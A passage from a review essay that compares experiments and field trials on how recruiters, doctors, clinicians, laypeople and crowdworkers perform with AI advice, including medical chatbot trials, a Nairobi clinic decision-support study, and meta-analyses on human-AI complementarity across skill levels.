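| Stronger | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop making an effort. The evidence on time is strong. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application, though they opened hardly any more of the information in it. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker, because the one-point difference between the stronger and weaker AI could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI had a clearer advantage only on a ten-point score that also included their confidence, and even that result was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

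The instructions may have contributed to the difference. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the instructions described the stronger AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". The experiment cannot separate the effect of this wording from the effect of the accuracy figures.

Collins also points out that recruiters with the stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, but they scored 74%. Recruiters with the perfect AI, who had read that it was correct in more than 99% of cases, still overruled it about 15% of the time. Like the loan officers and the prostate radiologists, these recruiters lost more accuracy by relying on AI too little than by relying on it too much, although the paper's title suggests that over-reliance was the problem.

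According to the paper, the weaker AI mainly helped experienced recruiters. It raised accuracy by 3.1 points among those who considered themselves experienced and by 0.4 points among the rest, but this difference could be due to chance.

The recruiters were professionals, but because the task had to have right answers, it left out much of their job, such as spotting a reliable colleague or a promising career changer. The results therefore show how accurately recruiters predict a test score with AI, which may differ from how well they hire. The experiment did not examine whether the AI made their choices more or less biased.

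### Interviews by AI, decisions by people

Field experiments study the whole hiring job, but they have no known right answer against which to score decisions. In the largest, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports 53,660 applications in the direct comparison between human and AI interviewers.

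Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants interviewed by the AI and 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Because these figures cover everyone in each group, including people who received no offer, the researchers did not need to know how rejected applicants would have performed. Most of the 17% reflects the additional offers. If people who received offers had been equally likely to stay for a month in both groups, 12% more offers would have led to 12% more people staying that long.

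The additional hires therefore seem to have been at least as good by the company's standard, which is whether people start the job and stay for a month. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. But a month is short, and this standard would suit few jobs outside high-volume recruitment. The first author took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

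The AI in this experiment collected information but recommended nobody, so the experiment does not test how people use AI advice. Recruiters also scored their own interviews in one group and the AI's interviews in the other, so some of the difference between the groups may come from judging a conversation they took no part in. Recruiters gave the AI's interviews higher scores, but they put less weight on those scores and more on a language test.

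The company's recruiters had not expected these results. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a survey in which about 60% of them predicted that the AI would conduct worse interviews, and about half predicted that the people it interviewed would be less likely to stay. Like the fraud analysts who felt more confident with explanations that did not help them, the recruiters misjudged what a system would do for their work.

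The evidence on bias comes from a survey of applicants, in which 3.3% of the AI group and 6.0% of the human group said they had experienced gender discrimination. This suggests that applicants in the AI group felt more fairly treated, but not that the recruiters' decisions were fairer.

### Recruiters who see an AI's assessment

Aka and colleagues tested something closer to advice. In their first experiment, an AI interviewed 1,108 applicants for junior technical jobs and rated their skills. Some recruiters saw these ratings when they drew up their shortlists, and others saw only the CV and an automatic score for how well it matched the job. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. The manager passed 46% of the finalists chosen with the AI's ratings and 29% of the others.

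With only 140 finalists, the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points. Each recruiter worked either with the ratings or without them throughout, so differences between individual recruiters may explain some of the result. Two of the paper's authors worked for the company that makes the AI.

The manager's decision is a sensible measure of a recruiter's success, since recruiters are meant to find people the manager will want. It is a less convincing measure of who would do the job well. The manager and the AI both judged people by an interview, so they may have rewarded the same skill at being interviewed, and the researchers did not follow the new employees at work. The comparison was not designed to measure bias.

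### Following applicants to other employers

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found a way to study applicants whom an employer rejects. They advertised real technology jobs in the United States and had professional recruiters and a commercial AI separately score 1,019 recorded interviews. A year later, they looked up applicants' careers on LinkedIn, regardless of who had hired them. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior that job was.

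This is some of the best evidence on accuracy in hiring, but it measures success in the job market as a whole, which depends partly on what other employers look for. The AI's developer supplies many large companies, and if some of them used the same system to screen these applicants, its scores would predict who got a job even if they were only weakly related to who was good at it. The study also compared recruiters and AI working separately, so it cannot show what recruiters would do if they could see the AI's scores.

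The recruiters' scores varied over the working day, as did how well those scores predicted careers. This gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that people judge differently over a long series of judgments, this time in professionals doing their normal work.

The share of women would have been over 10 percentage points higher on a shortlist based on the AI's scores than on one based on the recruiters' scores. The difference alone does not show which of them was biased, because real applicants may differ in ability, unlike the invented ones on Prolific. But the AI also predicted careers better than the recruiters did, which makes it less likely that it was simply favouring women.

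The way the AI collected information had the opposite effect. Applicants had to record their answers with no interviewer present, which cut the share who continued their application by about half. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording. Whether such a system leads a firm to hire more women depends on both effects, but an experiment that gives participants a fixed set of CVs can measure only what happens to the applicants who stayed.

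## Medical chatbots: written cases, members of the public and working clinics

In the earlier studies, the AI gave every user the same advice on a given case. A chatbot built on a large language model responds to what the user types, so two people with the same case can get different advice. If a person using a chatbot does worse than the chatbot alone, they may have rejected good advice, as the prostate radiologists often did, or may never have received it.

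### Doctors with written cases

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 American doctors in general medicine, about half of them still in specialist training. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written descriptions of real patients. None of these cases had been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. For each case, every doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the whole answer.

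The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The true difference could be anything from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors and GPT-4 worked under different conditions. The researchers had refined GPT-4's prompt and gave it every case in full, whereas the doctors wrote their own prompts, and nine of the 25 with access had used such a model at most once. People had also already done part of the diagnostic work by choosing and organising the facts in each case. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-4 should diagnose patients without supervision.

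The doctors may have written poor prompts, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

In a later experiment, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors the same kind of cases and scored their answers in the same way, but told the doctors to paste each case in full into a customised version of GPT-4. One group could see the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first and pasted in their answers with the case, and the AI then compared its own analysis with theirs.

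Doctors scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second. Before seeing the AI's answers, the second group scored 75%, almost the same as the unaided doctors in the first trial. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its summary, and neither group did significantly worse than the AI alone.

This suggests that doctors can get most of the benefit of GPT-4 if they give it the whole case and follow a set procedure. But the customised model also offered more diagnoses than the doctors had to list, and a member of the research team demonstrated it at the start of each session. The second group may have improved partly because they had another chance to think about each case.

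The AI's second opinion was also less independent than the researchers had intended. They had told it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. An AI that is biased towards the doctor's first diagnosis is less likely to catch a mistake in it.

### Decisions about treatment

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial on deciding what to do for a patient, which often has no single right answer. For example, if a scan happens to show a lump in the lung, an immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to return, while repeated scans may suit someone who is already seriously ill. The trial had 92 doctors and five cases, and appeared in Nature Medicine in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient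 care tasks*.

This time GPT-4 helped doctors, who averaged 43.0% with it and 35.7% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The scoring lists included every reasonable point that a panel of experts could think of, so the low percentages do not mean that the doctors gave poor care.

The scoring may explain part of the gain. Graders gave points for good suggestions but did not deduct points for bad ones, so a longer answer was more likely to score well. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that doctors using GPT-4, which tends to write at length, may have scored better simply by writing more.

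*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, lists the task, the available information, the scoring and the way doctors used the model as possible reasons why the two trials differ. The size of the model's lead over unaided doctors does not explain the difference. In diagnosis, GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than unaided doctors but raised doctors' scores by only about two points. In treatment decisions, it scored only about seven points higher but raised their scores by nearly seven points.

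People with less training than doctors may gain far more from using a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who used a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who did not. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The cases and scoring differed from those in the trials with doctors, so training may not explain the whole difference. Still, a hospital that used the students' results to predict how much its doctors would gain could greatly overestimate the benefit.

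### Members of the public

Laypeople are the right participants for a study of chatbots that people consult at home. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people selected to represent UK adults. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

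Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows the results reported in Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026).

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
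|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. The models could evidently name the conditions, but most of their users did not reach the right answer.

Bean and colleagues found that users often did not know which facts to give the model. They also found that the models gave very different answers to slightly different questions, and that users could not tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones mixed in with them. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that some users misunderstood the advice or ignored it.

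Reuters gives an example of how much the wording mattered. Two participants had the same scenario, a life-threatening bleed on the brain. One mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly advised going to hospital. The other described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot recommended lying down in a dark room.

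The second participant had given the model enough information to recognise an emergency, so the user was not to blame for the failure. The main fault was in how the model responded to a small change of wording. A measure of over-reliance would describe this failure poorly, because it would count a participant who followed the advice as over-relying on the AI, even though a layperson had little reason to doubt the advice.

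Better conversations would not have prevented every error, because the models recommended the right course of action only 56.3% of the time even when given the full scenario.

The participants were the kind of people who would use a medical chatbot, but they were not ill. Someone with a real headache can say how it feels and when it started, whereas a participant knows only what the scenario mentions. A frightened person might also go to hospital whatever the chatbot recommends. The trial therefore cannot show exactly how often people with real symptoms would make the wrong choice.

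*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) involved real patients with urgent complaints at a primary care clinic. They first had a text conversation with AMIE, a Google system that asks about symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. AMIE's diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although it had no access to the patients' medical records.

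These patients evidently told AMIE enough for it to be useful. This is consistent with the British trial, because AMIE takes the patient's history as a doctor would, while users of a general chatbot may have to decide what to mention. The study also judged AMIE's conclusions, not what patients would have done with its advice alone.

### Why simulated users give a different answer

A trial with over a thousand people is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of a chatbot. Developers can instead have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues found that standard tests that involve no real people had not predicted how badly their participants would do.

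A simulated patient probably does the task better than a real person would. It is given the whole scenario and can report every symptom in clear medical English, while a real person may leave out a stiff neck because it seems unrelated to a headache. If the scenario contains a doctor's phrase such as "worst headache ever", the simulated patient may repeat it, and the chatbot will pass a test that it would fail with someone who said "terrible". The simulated patient may also have enough medical knowledge to pick out the one good suggestion in a long reply.

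Simulations can be more realistic than this. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of chatbots that advise people in Kenya, South Africa and India on how urgently they need care. The researchers modelled their simulated users on real conversations, and local teams checked them. Real conversations were still longer and more varied than the simulated ones, and the researchers recommend continuing to monitor a chatbot once it is in use.

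Tests with simulated patients are more useful for finding a chatbot's faults than for proving it safe. A chatbot that misses an emergency when a cooperative simulated patient describes it fully will probably miss it with a real patient too. Success with the simulated patient is much weaker evidence that the chatbot would recognise the emergency in practice, because a real patient may describe it differently.

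### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, an assistant that uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record while the clinician fills it in. A green mark means it has found no problem, and a yellow mark means it has a comment the clinician may want to read. A red warning means a possible danger, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing. Clinicians don't have to write prompts, because they already describe each patient in the record.

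Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The comparison covers 39,579 visits between January and April 2025. (The paper's summary gives 39,849, but the two groups add up to the smaller number.) A panel of 108 doctors who knew nothing about the assistant looked for errors in a random sample of the records. The table shows the results for the main seven weeks. Its error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's relative and absolute reductions.

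| Kind of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are substantial improvements by professionals treating real patients, but the panel saw only the records. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were about a fifth longer than their colleagues'. Some of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better notes rather than better care. Better notes are less likely to explain the fall in wrong prescriptions. The doctors on the panel also agreed only modestly about which records contained errors.

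The effect on patients is uncertain. In follow-up calls after eight days, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group did not feel better. This difference could easily be due to chance. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

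OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### Getting clinicians to use it

Penda had introduced an earlier version of AI Consult in 2024. Clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice, and *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that they also had to choose one of four kinds of request. They used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

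The assistant ran automatically, but its warnings made little difference at first. Korom and colleagues measured how often a visit ended with a red warning unresolved. For clinicians without access to the assistant, the software recorded the warnings it would have given. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning.

The researchers watched clinicians at work and found that the assistant often responded too slowly to be useful, a problem that had not appeared in testing. Engineers reduced the average delay to under three seconds. Managers also explained the assistant's value, chose a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved warnings then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

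Treatment errors were 4% less common with the AI during the introductory month and 13% less common afterwards. Korom and colleagues attribute the improvement to the campaign, but the faster software may also have contributed. The published margins of error are also wide enough that the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. A vignette trial would have missed the problem, because its participants only have the cases to work on.

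Clinicians also seem to have learned from the assistant. The share of visits in which its first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but not in the other group. More complete notes would also lead to fewer warnings, so part of the fall may come from clinicians learning what to write to avoid one.

### A trial that followed patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, mainly to measure the same assistant's effect on patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

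The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but they could have been from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The adjustment reversed the direction because the two groups had different shares of patients from each clinic. One clinic, for example, accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group but only 9% in the other group. Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted figure is strong evidence of benefit or harm. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic for an assistant that clinicians could ignore. They estimate that detecting modest effects on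 rarer outcomes, such as hospital admission, would take more than 100,000 patients, about as many as in the Swedish mammography trial.

Expert reviewers again judged the records better with AI Consult, and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But there was no clear change in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly.

Reviewers also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought only 28% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were justified. The trial added no incentives to use the assistant, so it may show what happens without a campaign like Penda's.

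The trial began four days after the period covered by the first study. If some clinicians in its control group had already learned from using AI Consult, the trial would underestimate the assistant's effect.

### Newer models on the same cases

These studies tested models that are now old. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave the cases from both trials by Goh and colleagues to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The table shows median scores, which differ slightly from the averages above.

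| | Diagnosis | Treatment decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 74% | 34% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 86% |

Doctors using GPT-4 made treatment decisions about as well as the model alone. This may not hold for GPT-4's successors, because o1-preview scored twice as high as GPT-4 on these decisions. In diagnosis, GPT-4's scores were already high enough to leave little room for improvement, and the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

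Brodeur and colleagues also used the unedited records of real emergency patients, which partly answers the objection that people had tidied up the written cases. When patients had just arrived, the o1 model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two experienced doctors. No doctor used the model in any of these tests, so they cannot show whether its higher scores would lead to better decisions.

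A team that repeats a GPT-4 trial may be testing a different system under the same name, because OpenAI updates the model behind its consumer product without announcing every change. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports that GPT-4's results on questions for the British medical licensing exam improved over 18 months.

Findings about how people behave may last longer, though better software could change some of them. Patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms that seem unimportant to them, but a model that asks good questions could make up for this. A more accurate model would not by itself help clinicians who do not read its warnings. At Penda, unresolved warnings became about half as common within weeks, even though the model was still GPT-4o.

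## When novices and experts give different results

The seven cases differ in which features of the job changed from one study to the next. The table takes one comparison from each.

| Comparison | What changed | Did the conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|
| Courts: crowdworkers online, then judges at work | Participants, task, consequences, setting | Partly. Both groups followed risk scores only some of the way, but some judges made better decisions than an algorithm. |
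| Fraud: the same three analysts in two experiments | Task | Yes. The AI's score lowered their accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. |
| Mammography: radiologists in the clinic, then some of them in the laboratory | Task, consequences, setting | Yes. They missed fewer cancers in the laboratory. |
| Chest X-rays: radiologists, then other doctors | Participants | Mostly not. Wrong advice cost both groups about as much accuracy, though radiologists rejected it more often. |
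| Prostate scans: crowdworkers judging reviews, then radiologists reading scans | Participants, task | Partly. Both groups ignored right advice about as often, but wrong advice misled the radiologists less. |
| Hiring: crowdworkers, then human resources and bank staff | Participants, task | Yes. Crowdworkers copied the AI's bias, while the professionals largely ignored its advice. |
| Chatbots: doctors making diagnoses, then doctors choosing treatments | Task | Yes. GPT-4 clearly helped only with treatment. |

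In the fraud, mammography and GPT-4 comparisons, the participants or at least their profession stayed the same, and the conclusion changed each time.

Seven comparisons are too few to show that participants matter less than tasks, and chance may explain part of the fraud result. Only the chest X-ray comparison changed the participants and nothing else, and both of its groups were doctors. Replacing radiologists with crowdworkers would be a much bigger change.

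### Which partner is better alone

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests why changing the participants matters in some studies and not in others. They combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points between the averages.

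People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners (g = −0.23). The results depended heavily on which partner was better alone:

| Better alone | Person with AI, compared with person alone | Person with AI, compared with the better partner |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Person | 0.40 | 0.46 |

When the person is the better partner, the two comparisons are the same, and the figures in the bottom row differ only because they come from separate statistical models.

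The sign changes because the result depends on how people compare with the AI before they receive its advice. Advice usually improves their score somewhat. If they already scored higher than the AI, any improvement makes the combination better than either alone. If they scored well below the AI, they can improve a lot and still score below it.

Experts and novices can give different results even if they treat advice in exactly the same way. Suppose, for example, that an AI is right in 750 of 1,000 cases, an expert in 800 and a novice in 600, and that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to either person's. Both people keep 70% of their right answers when the AI is wrong, and correct 60% of their wrong answers when the AI is right.

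| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 600 | 450 |
| Person right, AI wrong: right answers kept | 140 of 200 | 105 of 150 |
| Person wrong, AI right: wrong answers corrected | 90 of 150 | 180 of 300 |
| Right with the AI's advice | 830 | 735 |

With the AI's help, the expert gains only 30 cases but does better than the AI alone, while the novice gains 135 and still does worse than the AI alone. A researcher who substituted the novice for the expert would overestimate how much the AI helps the expert and wrongly conclude that the AI does better without a human reviewer.

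The experiment with birds and fake reviews follows this pattern. The AI scored 73% on both tasks. People scored 81% on birds and 55% on reviews by themselves, and 90% and 69% with the AI's advice. If they had kept and corrected answers at the same rates as in the invented example, they would have scored 83% on birds and 70% on reviews with advice. Their actual score was close to this on reviews but seven points higher on birds. This fits the suggestion by Vaccaro and colleagues that people who are good at a task are also better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

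Other features of the experiment may have contributed. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but took 10 of each person's 30 cases from groups on which it did much worse. Some participants also saw notes about its accuracy on those groups. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot in pictures of birds than in reviews.

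### Why participant type made no difference on average

Cabrera and colleagues recruited all 225 participants through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to a task. People from the same pool were stronger than the AI on the bird task and weaker than it on the review task. A label such as "crowdworker" therefore does not indicate whether the person or the AI is stronger. This helps explain why the 2024 meta-analysis found, surprisingly, the same average effect compared with the better of the two alone (−0.23) for experts and non-experts. The difference between crowdworkers (−0.29) and everyone else (−0.14) was not significant either.

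A rough calculation shows how experts and novices could have the same average even if skill matters a great deal. Let *s* be the share of experiments in which people are better than the AI. Using the two figures from the meta-analysis:

average effect = 0.46 × *s* − 0.54 × (1 − *s*) = *s* − 0.54

The average is −0.23 when *s*, the share of comparisons in which people outperform the AI, is 31%. The share in the whole meta-analysis was similar, at 121 of 370 comparisons, or 33%. If experts and novices each outperformed the AI in about a third of their own comparisons, both groups would average about −0.23.

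That is plausible because researchers choose tasks to suit their participants. They give scans to radiologists and hotel reviews to crowdworkers, and an AI can outperform the participants on both tasks. The meta-analysis therefore mostly compares experts on difficult tasks with novices on tasks that need no training. It does not estimate what would happen if crowdworkers read the radiologists' scans. Without help, crowdworkers would be less accurate than radiologists, so an AI that was less accurate than the radiologists could be more accurate than the crowdworkers.

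Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to participant type and more to how well each partner performs alone. This is sensible for predicting whether a combination will outperform both partners, but it does not justify replacing experts with novices, because that changes how well the human partner performs. The margins of error for the two groups were also about ±0.2 to ±0.3, so the analysis could have missed a moderate difference between them.

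### The 2026 update

*AutoAnalysis*, the meta-analysis of generative AI that Vaccaro and colleagues published in October 2026, adds new studies as they appear. AI agents find the papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different developer matched 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include.

Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two on its own (g = −0.35). As in the earlier analysis, people gained more from AI when it was better than they were (p = 0.007).

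This time participant type made a difference, with crowdworkers gaining less from AI than other participants (p < 0.001). If crowdworkers are less skilled, they should have gained more, going by the invented example. But the "other participants" group is not limited to experts and probably includes many students, because the search drew partly on reviews of education research.

The tasks may also have differed. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each study characteristic separately, although some, such as participant type and task, tend to occur together. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they call the analysis exploratory.

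Study size is another possible explanation. The smaller experiments in the update reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Crowdworkers are easy to recruit in large numbers, so experiments that use them may report smaller gains partly because those experiments have more participants.

### Different levels of skill on the same task

A better test is to give the same cases and the same AI to people with different levels of skill. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, did this with volunteers on Stall Catchers, a website where the public helps with Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and marking each vessel as flowing or stalled.

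The least skilled volunteers improved with the AI's advice but were still less accurate than the AI. The most skilled could generally tell when to follow the advice, and they usually maintained or improved their accuracy. Results varied most among volunteers about as accurate as the AI, and some of them did worse with its advice.

Inkpen and colleagues also tested three versions of the AI that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they found it easier to reject a false alarm than to notice a stall the AI had missed. They improved with a version that raised more false alarms but missed fewer stalls. A version chosen to suit novices could be wrong for experts if the two groups have different weaknesses.

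In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets from earlier studies of doctors and laypeople. In five of the studies, the same people had judged the same cases with and without AI. The researchers divided each study's participants into three groups by their accuracy without AI. AI advice helped all three groups, and people who were more accurate without it were generally more accurate with it too.

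Across all ten datasets, when the advice contradicted people's first answers, they accepted 34% of the correct advice and rejected 80% of the incorrect advice. Crowdworkers judging hotel reviews and radiologists reading prostate scans also mostly kept their first answers, so the habit is not limited to either group.

Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. It improved dermatologists' accuracy by three percentage points. But in three of 16 comparisons, all from a study of fake hotel reviews, it did worse than giving people AI advice with explanations. Participants in that study were right only 51.1% of the time on their own, so the second person was almost guessing. A researcher who had tested the procedure only on these novices might have rejected it for dermatologists too.

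### Whether experts ignore advice

According to Wolczynski and colleagues, earlier research found that experts rely too little on advice and novices too much. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of tutors, seems to confirm this. After a short lesson on effective praise, 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

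| | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Errors on cases the AI got wrong, without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Errors on the same kind of cases, with the AI's verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |

Wrong advice increased the tutors' error rate by 14 percentage points and the Prolific participants' by 22. Judging from the overall scores, correct advice raised accuracy by roughly 5 points among tutors and 9 among Prolific participants. The Prolific participants seem to have followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong, which helped them because the AI was usually right. If each group had responded to advice as it did here, but the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time, the tutors would have scored higher. The level of AI accuracy that researchers choose can therefore affect which group appears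 to use AI better.

The study provides only weak evidence that professionals gain less, because the difference between the two groups' gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Without AI, the tutors' professional training gave them no measurable advantage over the Prolific participants on this task, perhaps because everyone had just taken the lesson.

Logg and colleagues (2019) found a clearer difference in how much people used advice. They gave the same four questions to 301 crowdworkers and 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government. Participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the chances of three events, two of them political. Everyone then saw the same advice and could revise their answers. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from people.

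Logg and colleagues found that crowdworkers gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals gave the advice little weight whatever its source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the crowdworkers' when both groups were told the advice came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the advice made the professionals less accurate.

That conclusion rests on only three events. The researchers scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, and the advice scored 0.08, 0.42 and 1.55. Its average of 0.68 was worse than the 0.50 that someone would have scored by giving every event a 50% chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these professionals discounted advice, but a poor test of whether they were wrong to do so.

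### Professionals working with an AI agent

People can differ more in how they use AI agents, which carry out whole pieces of work, than in how they use a system that gives one verdict per case. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company as they used an agent and described their thinking aloud. The researchers classed eight of them as experts and 12 as novices, based on how they rated their own skill and experience in data science.

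Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so they had to invent a stand-in. Without human guidance, the agent made the serious mistake of building the stand-in from certain facts about employees and then using the same facts to predict it. The resulting model appeared very accurate but had learned nothing about who leaves.

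Novices more often handed the whole task to the agent, and their work was about 15 percentage points more complete. Experts more often divided the task into steps and questioned the agent's choices. They scored 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for novices. Which group appears to use the agent better therefore depends on whether a study measures completion or understanding.

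Experts did not reliably avoid the agent's mistake. Four of the six experts who built a model made the mistake without noticing, as did seven of the nine novices. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, and the experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. Ma and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses for larger studies, because they come from 20 people at one company working under a tight time limit. Experts might have completed as much as the novices if they had been given several days, as real applicants for the data science job were.

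Experience can also change whether AI saves time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, describes a study in which AI raised the productivity of inexperienced customer-support staff by roughly 30% or more. In another study, AI tools from early 2025 made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower on code they knew well, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The two jobs are too different to isolate the effect of experience, and AI programming tools have improved greatly since then. But a company that used the customer-support result to predict how AI would affect its senior programmers could have wrongly expected them to work faster.

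### When novice results are likely to carry over

A novice study is most likely to predict whether experts with AI will beat the AI alone if novices and experts are both clearly less accurate than the AI and have the same information. With the AI's help, both groups will then usually score between their own unaided accuracy and the AI's, as crowdworkers did on hotel reviews and radiologists did on prostate scans. The tendency to only partly follow advice is also likely to carry over from novices to experts, since both groups show it across many tasks.

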